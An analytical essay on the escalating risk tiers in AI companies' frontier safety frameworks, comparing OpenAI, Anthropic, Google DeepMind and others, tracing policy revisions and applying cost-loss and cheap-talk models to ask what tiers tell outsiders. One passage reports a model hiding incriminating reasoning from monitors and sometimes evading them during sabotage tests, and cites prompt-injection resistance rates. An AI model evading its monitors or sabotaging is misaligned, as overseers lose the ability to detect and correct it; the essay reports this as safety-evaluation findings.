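# Do escalating risk tiers in AI safety frameworks communicate anything to their audiences?

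## What are AI risk tiers, and whom are they meant to inform?

AI risk tiers are levels on a scale, like hurricane categories, that developers use to grade how dangerous an AI model is or would be without safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grades models High or Critical. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has used numbered AI Safety Levels, and Google uses Critical Capability Levels. Most scales cover only the most severe harms, chiefly from biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that people can no longer control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

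Each scale belongs to a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does at each tier. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to write one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, trace laws in California, New York and the European Union back to these frameworks.

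### A worked case

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model and wants to know whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company followed until February 2026, has staff first check whether the model is notably more capable than the last one they tested in full. If it is, they test it thoroughly against a capability threshold, a described ability that puts a model in a higher tier once the model has it. The threshold here is CBRN-3 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

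Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If it cannot, it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Since October 2024, the number has referred to the set of safeguards rather than the model.) Some of these safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model for dangerous purposes. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from thieves who do not work for a state. Meanwhile, testers run another round of tests to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic may then release it.

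Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, keeps nearly the same threshold but narrows it to chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Its ASL-3 measures include automatic filters on conversations, exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for outsiders who find a way around the filters.

Bengio and colleagues call this kind of rule an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer takes a stated action. In 2025 several developers announced either that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold or that the models had set off early alerts. They applied heavier safeguards as a precaution, so a tier can reflect uncertainty about a model as well as a finding about it.

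### The companies' scales

Bengio and colleagues also drew up a table of the frameworks in February 2026, but it was soon out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February and dropped the escalating series of ASLs. On 8 April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement for the company's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Google added a lower tier to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) added a note to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* saying that this tier should help Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, spot less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI (2026) kept High and Critical, but on 28 May it added a second scale, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements.

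| Company | Tiers, lowest first | What reaching a tier sets off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds, not one ladder: known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | ASL-3 safeguards for known weapons, and at least as strong for novel ones; published risk reports; for automated research, security projects and close logging of internal work | Anthropic, July 2026 |
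| OpenAI (own policy) | High; Critical | High: security controls, and for weapons and cyber also safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| OpenAI (legal compliance) | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | No release while the remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI accepts | OpenAI, May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level; Critical Capability Level | Tracked: a review of the risk left after safeguards. Critical: also a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) and a recommended level of security | Google, April 2026 |
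| Meta | Moderate or lower; High; Critical | The tier fixes the safeguards that Meta must have in place before it considers release | Meta, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Low; Medium; High; Critical | High and Critical: further review and safeguards | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Amazon | One critical threshold per risk | No public release without appropriate safeguards | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
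| NVIDIA | MR1 to MR5 | From engineers' own records at MR1 to approval by an independent committee at MR5 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Cohere (Canada) | Low; Medium; High; Very High | Safeguards fitted to the system and its use | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Levels 1 to 4 | From basic safeguards to maximum security | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
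| Naver (South Korea) | Low risk; Risk identified; High risk | Release with monitoring; restrict or withhold; do not deploy | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
| xAI | Scores on public tests of dangerous abilities | Heavier safeguards in high-risk scenarios | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Magic (US start-up) | Scores on capability tests | Tests for dangerous abilities, then safeguards or a halt to development | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |

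The number of levels ranges from one at Amazon to five at NVIDIA, and companies use the same words differently. OpenAI may sell a model it rates High once the model has adequate safeguards, whereas Naver does not deploy a system it rates high risk. Even OpenAI's own two scales are not fully consistent. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. But the newer framework counts a harm as severe from 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the thousands of deaths in the older one. Hardly any company gives a number for the risk itself. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical limits are normal.

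### Triggers and signals

A tier can serve as a trigger, a signal, or both. A trigger sets off an action fixed in advance. For example, when a model reaches CBRN-3, Anthropic switches on the ASL-3 safeguards. A signal informs people, who then decide for themselves what to do, if anything.

OpenAI used a risk tier as both a trigger and a signal in a 2026 public notice announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The company described its framework as a guide for planning its own actions as new capabilities emerged, which makes the tier a trigger. It said it published the notice to be transparent with the public and with the safety and security communities, which makes the tier a signal to them.

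Judging a tier as a trigger takes different evidence from judging it as a signal. A tier works as a trigger if the action follows, even if nobody outside the company has heard of it, but it works as a signal only if someone decides differently because of it. Evidence that Anthropic tightened its filters therefore wouldn't show that a health ministry learned anything useful, and public confusion wouldn't show that the tier failed inside the company.

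Using tiers to trigger safeguards can also make them less informative. One of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its policy in 2026, as Williams and Freund report, was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. If that is right, the more demanding the action tied to a tier, the less outsiders can take a low tier at face value. Anthropic now provides much of its information through Risk Reports, assessments it plans to publish every three to six months. These explain its reasoning at length, though the company still largely assesses itself.

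### Who might act on a tier

Tiers are most clearly useful to people inside the company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the tier, and one of them later approves the release, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. A tier mostly triggers decisions by these people and is more of a signal to their colleagues. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and any employee who suspects a breach of the policy can report it anonymously.

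Governments could demand tests, try to delay a release, or strengthen defences such as disease surveillance. But companies' commitments to inform them are sometimes narrow. Google aims to share information with the authorities if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Under that wording, Google need not tell a government about a model whose safeguards Google considers adequate.

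Business customers decide whether to buy a model, which of their systems to connect to it, and what controls of their own to add. A tier may also change the product they get. For example, a biotechnology firm could find that the ASL-3 filters block legitimate work and have to seek an exemption. Software defenders, who maintain and patch programs and networks, perhaps have the most urgent need for a warning about cyber capabilities. They can install updates, take exposed machines offline or put more staff on call before attackers get a comparable model.

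In 2025, Anthropic named the public among the audiences for its policy, along with other companies and regulators. People can update their phones, avoid a product or press politicians for stricter rules. But a household can do almost nothing to protect itself from a biological weapon that a stranger might build with a model's help. There may still be good democratic reasons to tell people about such a risk, but telling them cannot help them protect themselves the way a storm warning does.

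### From warning to action

A signal changes something only if its audience receives it, understands it, believes it, judges it relevant and acts on it.

If OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model, a hospital's IT manager might never see the notice. A manager who did see it would need to know that Critical ranks above High, that it roughly means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has". The manager would also have to believe a warning from a company that sells such models, and conclude that the hospital is at risk, perhaps from a system that no attacker can use yet. Acting on the warning would then require authority, staff and a time when the wards can do without their computers.

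If 80% of the people who reach each link get past it, the share who act is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. The 80% figure is only an illustration, but it shows that a signal can lose most of its audience even when no single link is especially weak. We can therefore infer little from one link. An experiment that asks volunteers to rank the labels measures whether they understand them, not whether they would patch a server. An extra tier could sharpen understanding or help people judge whether a warning concerns them, but it would not help a manager who never saw the notice.

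### Why compare AI tiers with weather warnings?

There is little direct evidence on how outsiders respond to AI risk tiers, but a great deal on how people respond to weather warnings, which are also graded and issued before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers have spent decades asking residents what they understood from these warnings and what they did. Forecasters tracking an unsettled storm also face much the same uncertainty as AI developers. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that a new model had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

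The comparison is weaker in other respects. Storms come often and everyone can see afterwards whether they struck, so forecasters can check their warnings against the outcome and residents learn how far to trust them. The catastrophes at the top of the AI scales have not happened, and if safeguards prevent one, the result will look like a false alarm. Public forecasters also don't profit from storms, whereas an AI company sells the models it grades. This could push the grade down, because a higher tier brings costs, or up, because a dangerous model is also an impressive one.

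AI risk tiers also differ from hurricane categories because assigning a high tier leads to a change in the risk, while rating a hurricane does not weaken it. After a company places a model in a high tier, it adds safeguards, and everyone else faces the residual risk, the risk that remains after those safeguards. This makes the tier awkward for outsiders to interpret, since it usually describes the model before the safeguards are added.

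Findings about how people read ordered labels should therefore apply to AI risk tiers better than findings about trust. People's trust in weather warnings rests on long experience of comparing the warnings with the weather that followed.

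## What does a company's risk tier tell a reader?

OpenAI's High rating describes a model's capability and Anthropic's ASL-3 label describes a set of safeguards, but a reader could easily mistake both for measures of danger. OpenAI aims to rate a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, and its staff test that version with the strongest settings and supporting software they have. Customers never get that version, so the rating does not measure the residual risk that they and everyone else face.

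### When the lower tier is the more dangerous one

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse each of two models. Without safeguards, the model rated Critical would enable 100 of them to do serious harm, and the model rated High would enable 10. If the Critical model's safeguards stop 99.9% of the people who would otherwise have succeeded, we should expect 0.1 successes. If the High model's safeguards stop only 90%, we should expect one, which makes the model in the lower tier ten times as dangerous in use.

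These numbers are invented, and a reader can't replace them with real ones from the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies and found that none set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how many attempts to bypass them may succeed.

Two OpenAI models show how hard it is to compare the risks of models in use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report that OpenAI published with the model, rates Astra Critical for cyber capabilities, one tier above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra was better at resisting malicious instructions that testers hid in material it had to read. It withstood 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol, which means it failed about 2 times in 1,000 rather than about 38. On the other hand, Astra was less likely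 than Sol to put incriminating information in the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Whether Astra is riskier in use than Sol depends on how much weight a reader gives each of these findings, and the tier doesn't help the reader decide that.

Companies sometimes describe the residual risk directly, usually in words. Anthropic called the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts harmfully) very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models, so "very low" evidently covers a range of risk levels.

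### How Anthropic's levels changed

In Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, labels such as ASL-2 and ASL-3 described both a model and the safeguards it needed. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the labels to safeguards and introduced capability thresholds to describe models, which let it tie protections to a particular ability instead of a broad class of model. The revision also relaxed the rule for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Such a model would automatically have needed stronger safeguards under the first policy, but after the revision it needed only further tests and quicker preparation of those safeguards.

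In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to have the tests for the next level ready by the time it built models at the current one. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to a threshold in biology and far from one in automated research, and a single number would not show the difference.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, because it thought the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model. That month, it also activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. A reader who had learned what ASL-3 meant from the previous version would therefore have expected slightly more protection than the standard now required.

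Since February 2026, Anthropic has used the ASL numbers only for protections it already has in place. It found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", so it now describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make. Nobody outside the company can say what ASL-4 would require. Anthropic also reworded the threshold for automated research in April and July 2026 and the one for novel weapons in May, so a verdict of "not crossed" in March may refer to a different threshold from the same verdict in August.

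### How OpenAI's levels changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four risk levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI planned to grade each model twice, before and after safeguards, in cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. In a made-up example scorecard, a model was Medium for persuasion before safeguards and Low afterwards. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade after safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that grade was High or lower.

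In April 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium tiers, saying they played no operational part in its work. It also gave up the second grade, which staff would have obtained by repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, a method OpenAI now called flawed. A model that refuses every dangerous question will score badly on such a test but may still help an attacker who finds a way round the refusals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group now judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is a more sensible question, but the answer no longer comes with a grade that outsiders could compare across models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would suffice.

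The two versions treat the most dangerous models as follows:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI grades | The model before and after safeguards | The model's capability before safeguards |
| Developing a model with Critical capability | Only if safeguards bring it down to High | Only once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which must then be in place during development |
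| Releasing it | Only if safeguards bring it down to Medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| If a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards | No exception | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under conditions |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with appropriate precautions. Both statements are accurate, but together they suggest that OpenAI had raised its limit by a tier. OpenAI assigned the old Medium rating after accounting for safeguards, but assigns the new High rating before accounting for them. Even under the 2023 rules, it could have released a model with High capability if safeguards reduced the risk to Medium or lower.

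The exception for rivals more clearly loosens the requirements. OpenAI may use it only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI changed the definitions as well. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Since 2025, doing so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" has been enough. OpenAI also removed persuasion, which used to have all four levels, from the framework. If a model has no persuasion tier, that now means OpenAI didn't grade it for persuasion, not that it received a low grade.

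### "Reached" or "not ruled out"?

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, stated that the company "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI stated that Astra had reached it. A reader who remembers only the word "Critical" would miss the difference between these two claims. OpenAI's wording is cautious at lower tiers too. It wrote that it was "treating" three GPT-5.6 models as High, which leaves open how sure it was that they deserved the rating.

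According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic acted on the same kind of doubt in 2025, when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without being certain that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

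A test can be good at ruling out a danger and bad at confirming it. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could really help a novice build a weapon. Suppose also that 95% of models with that ability would pass a written test, but so would 80% of models without it. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and raises the reader's estimate only to 54%. A failure would cut it to 20%. If a laboratory trial instead gives a positive result for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a positive result multiplies the odds by eight and raises the estimate to 89%. Once every new model passes the easy tests, only the slower and more expensive ones can provide much new information.

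To tell whether a model has reached a risk tier or the company just couldn't rule it out, an outsider would need to see the test scores and the thresholds the company set beforehand. OpenAI sets such thresholds for its automated tests, but its advisory group then weighs all the evidence and may reach a different conclusion. The outsider would also need to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. For weapons, the most useful evidence would be a trial comparing people who had the model's help with people who did not, along with the margin of error.

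AI companies could also help readers by saying which part of a definition a model had met. As OpenAI explained before releasing Astra, a model can be Critical in cybersecurity because it finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself or because it plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. A software company might prepare differently for each. The simplest thing an AI company could add is its own estimate of the probability that the model has the capability, because "cannot rule out" is compatible with both a 5% chance and a 95% chance.

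A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold sometimes keeps the lower rating. Anthropic treats several models as able to help with known weapons, but it has judged the threshold for novel weapons uncrossed, while admitting uncertainty. gentic.news argues that weak measurement creates a bias towards "not crossed". This is plausible when a company needs positive evidence before it raises a model's rating. The rating understates Anthropic's caution here, though, because the company added protections against novel weapons anyway.

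### Do new models still differ in tier?

In its system cards, Anthropic now calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. The table gives ratings of major Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and autumn 2026. Its entry for Claude Mythos Preview is based on *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card.

| Model | Rating | Source |
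|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution; weapons threshold not settled | gentic.news |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Below the threshold then in force for automated research, though this was getting harder to establish | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | CB-1 probably crossed | *CB Threat Models* |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | Anthropic |
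| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | Limited help with weapons, with some uncertainty; below the threshold for automated research | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 and the threshold for automated research | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | CB-1; below CB-2, with some uncertainty | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July 2026) | Treated as High for weapons and cyber; below High for self-improvement | OpenAI |
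| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated (August 2026) | Treated as High for weapons and cyber; below High for self-improvement | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical for cyber | OpenAI |

The weapons tiers barely distinguish one leading model from the next. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all fall between CB-1 and CB-2, and every GPT-5.6 model is High. Anthropic's safeguard label has been steady too. Opus 5 has the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8, and Opus 4 already had the ASL-3 label in May 2025. A reader who already knows that a model is among a company's best learns almost nothing more from these ratings.

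The tiers make some distinctions. Anthropic saw less danger in Sonnet 5, a less capable model, than in Mythos 5, and Astra's Critical rating reflected a real increase in cyber capabilities. But models in the same tier can differ in ways that matter to a customer. OpenAI gave Sol, Terra and Luna the same three ratings but adapted the safeguards to each model. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, and a reader can learn more about who could misuse the model from that restriction than from "CB-1".

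### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's ASL-3 can't be ranked against each other, because High is a level of capability and ASL-3 is a set of safeguards. The nearest match to High for biological and chemical weapons is Anthropic's CB-1 capability threshold. Both concern help for novices who want to make known weapons, but the wording differs. OpenAI considers whether the model would help people create a threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold also covers using the weapon, and applies only to weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model might therefore plausibly be High without reaching CB-1.

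The two companies' thresholds match less closely for automated research. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI can replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress. A rating below High is therefore more reassuring than one below Anthropic's threshold, because a model could do much more before reaching Anthropic's. OpenAI's Critical threshold can require progress at five times the 2024 pace, a greater acceleration than Anthropic's threshold requires. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold to compare with OpenAI's.

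It is also hard to tell how much risk Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels represent. In the version that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company linked them to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither the risk nor the harm. It had also made some precise wording vaguer. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration in AI research, while the later one referred only to "historical rates".

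Some companies also measure a model against what others have released. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind compared models with those already widely available. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. With this approach, two equally capable models could get different ratings because one came out six months later. This makes sense if the company wants to know how much danger it is adding, but a hospital or a government also needs to know the total danger.

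Safeguards can also be hard to compare, even though computer security has established standards. Google DeepMind refers to security levels published by the research organisation RAND. OpenAI lists many of the controls it would use for High models, but Stelling and colleagues gave it only 10% for stating what its security must achieve. Readers can't tell from a list of controls which attackers they are meant to keep out.

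### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how companies manage AI risks, scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted these from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. One researcher first assessed identification, analysis and treatment, another first assessed governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

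Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

Companies scored especially poorly on risk tolerance, the greatest risk that a company is willing to accept. None published a full statement of it, which would combine a harm with a probability, e.g. "less than a one in a million chance per year of killing 1,000 people". Meta did best with 22%, ahead of OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. OpenAI had defined severe harm but not how likely that harm would have to be for it to hold a model back. This is probably the most important gap for someone trying to interpret a tier. OpenAI can report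 that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk from a High model, but an outsider who does not know what OpenAI counts as sufficient has no basis for disagreeing.

I would treat the percentages with some caution, and trust the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in every framework more than the order of the companies. The researchers graded what companies had promised in writing, so a careful company that published little would score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. They also had to make judgments, such as whether a passage was worth 25% or 50%. They graded the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. In another assessment, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta only 5%, because that assessment covered more than the frameworks.

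There is still a good case that the frameworks have made AI companies more open. Before they existed, outsiders had no published rule they could use to check a decision to release a model. OpenAI now promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a major model, although it may redact or summarise them. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small next to that of competitors' models. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it's unclear what would count as a violation.

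Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently do more to help companies improve their own risk management than to help outsiders hold them to account. That seems right, but publication lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its commitments. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds. The final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Six other companies that promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, so outsiders could not check whether those companies had made similar changes.

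## When does an extra tier carry information?

A risk tier is worth something to a decision maker only if at least one of its possible values would change what that person does. If a hospital's IT manager installs every security update on the day it comes out, whether OpenAI rates a model High or Critical makes no difference to the updates, however accurate the rating is. Decision theorists measure the value of information by comparing the best result a person can expect with it to the best they can expect without it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy made the same point when he wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*).

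### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists often work out the value of a warning with the cost-loss model. A person can pay C for protection against some harm, or do nothing and lose L if the harm happens. If the chance of harm is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is cheaper whenever p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. In Palmer and Richardson's example, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so the person should take it when the chance of harm exceeds 10%.

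A hypothetical scale has five tiers, which correspond to a 1, 3, 10, 20 and 50% chance that attackers will break into an organisation's systems in the coming week. An online shop can put an engineer on call for $5,000 to prevent a loss of $100,000, so its cost-to-loss ratio is 0.05. A hospital would have to take its records offline, which costs $300,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million, so its ratio is 0.3. The table also assumes a frequency for each tier.

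| Tier | Chance of harm | Weeks in every 100 | Shop (ratio 0.05) | Hospital (ratio 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 2 | 3% | 20 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | Acts | Does nothing |
| 4 | 20% | 6 | Acts | Does nothing |
| 5 | 50% | 4 | Acts | Acts |

The shop acts at tier 3 and above, and the hospital acts only at tier 5. For either user alone, the five tiers carry two messages, act or don't act. For both together, they carry three: neither should act, only the shop should, or both should.

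The messages are still valuable. The average chance of harm is 5.4% a week, so without any warnings the shop would do best to keep an engineer on call every week, which would cost $500,000 over 100 weeks. With the tiers, it spends $100,000 on engineers and expects to lose $120,000 in the weeks when it does nothing, so it saves $280,000. The hospital's expected costs fall from $5.4 million to $4.6 million.

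A forecaster could merge tiers 3 and 4 without costing either organisation anything. If the forecaster merged tiers 2 and 3, the combined tier would mean a 5.3% chance of harm, and the shop would have to act every time it was issued. The shop would then spend an extra $100,000 to prevent $60,000 of expected losses. A boundary between two tiers is therefore useful only when it falls close to a point where somebody's decision changes.

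### How many decisions are there?

An audience whose decisions change at four different probability thresholds can use at most five tiers. More generally, the number of useful tiers is at most one more than the number of thresholds. Extra tiers are useful when audiences have different thresholds or when one audience has several actions to choose from.

Suppose the hospital could also check its backups, which is worth doing above a 2% chance of harm, and bring in extra staff, which is worth it above 15%. It would then do nothing at tier 1, check backups from tier 2, add staff at tier 4 and go offline at tier 5. The five tiers would distinguish four responses for the hospital alone. NVIDIA's five tiers may all be useful inside the company, since its framework ties them to different levels of review. A customer who only has to decide whether to buy the model can use at most two tiers.

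Weather forecasts provide some evidence that finer grades help when users differ. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of forecast of rainfall above 5 mm over Europe in the summer of 2014. One was a single detailed forecast that gave a yes or no, and the other used many runs of a weather model to give a probability. The yes-or-no forecast had no value for users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios (the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent), who did better by relying on how often such rain usually falls. The probability forecast helped a much wider range of users, but it also drew on more information, so its advantage didn't come only from having more grades.

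Who gains most from a forecast also depends on how common the harm is. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that a forecast is most valuable to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the event's usual frequency. For a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, those users are people who can protect themselves for a ten-thousandth of what they would lose. A government might be such a user in the case of a biological weapon, because it can spread the cost of disease surveillance over millions of people.

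### What a biased sender can communicate

The shop and the hospital could take the probabilities at face value because the forecaster had no stake in what they did. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows more than the receiver and also cares about the receiver's decision, and finds that such a sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. A biased expert can therefore credibly offer only something like a tier, rather than an exact figure.

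In the simplest version, the true danger is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The receiver wants the response to match the danger, while the sender wants it to be higher by b, the bias. Each loses in proportion to the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they want. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't check it.

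If the bias b is 0.1 and the receiver believed exact figures, a sender who saw a danger of 0.3 would report 0.4. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.1, the sender would add more, and exact figures would stop meaning anything. But two broad messages can still carry information. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the most informative result for this bias, in which one message covers dangers from 0 to 0.3 and the other everything above. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Senders who see less danger prefer the low message and those who see more prefer the high one, so none has a reason to lie.

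At each boundary, the sender must be indifferent between the messages on either side. Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) show that this makes each interval 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest interval has width w, N intervals have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b. That total must equal 1 and w must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Width of the lowest message | Width of the highest message |
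|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so nothing is communicated | 1 | 1 |

A company with a bias of 0.1 could publish a scale with ten tiers, and a reader who understood its incentives would still learn only whether the danger was above or below 0.3. The figures in the table are upper limits, because another stable outcome is always possible. In that outcome, which economists call babbling, the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose messages carefully.

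The width of the range each message covers matters as much as the number of messages. When the sender wants to exaggerate the danger, low ratings are precise and high ones are vague, and the reverse holds when the sender wants to play it down. With a downward bias of 0.1, the low message would cover everything from 0 to 0.7. Reassurance from a company that benefits from reassuring people should therefore move a reader's estimate less than a warning from the same company.

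### Which way would an AI company lean?

An AI company could be biased in either direction. A high rating makes an AI system look impressive, and overstating danger might also build support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Understating danger could help the company avoid a delayed release or attention from regulators. There is no obvious way to measure the bias b for a real company, so the model is better for understanding how incentives affect the tiers than for calculating how many a company should have.

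A company might also want different audiences to believe different things. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a sender with two receivers. When the sender cares equally about both and can only speak publicly, it behaves as if it were talking to one receiver with the average of the two biases, so opposite biases partly cancel out.

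Suppose a company wants customers to respond as though the danger were 0.15 higher than it is, and regulators as though it were 0.1 lower. In private, it could send each of them at most two distinct messages. In public, the two biases partly cancel, leaving an average of 0.025, and the company could send up to four. This is a good argument for publishing one rating for everyone instead of briefing investors and officials separately. A single public rating doesn't help if the company has reason to distort its message in the same direction for both audiences, for instance if both would punish it for admitting a danger.

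### Why acts can inform when words cannot

A company loses almost nothing by saying its model is dangerous. It loses sales by withholding the model, so withholding can be informative if a company with a safe model would not accept that loss.

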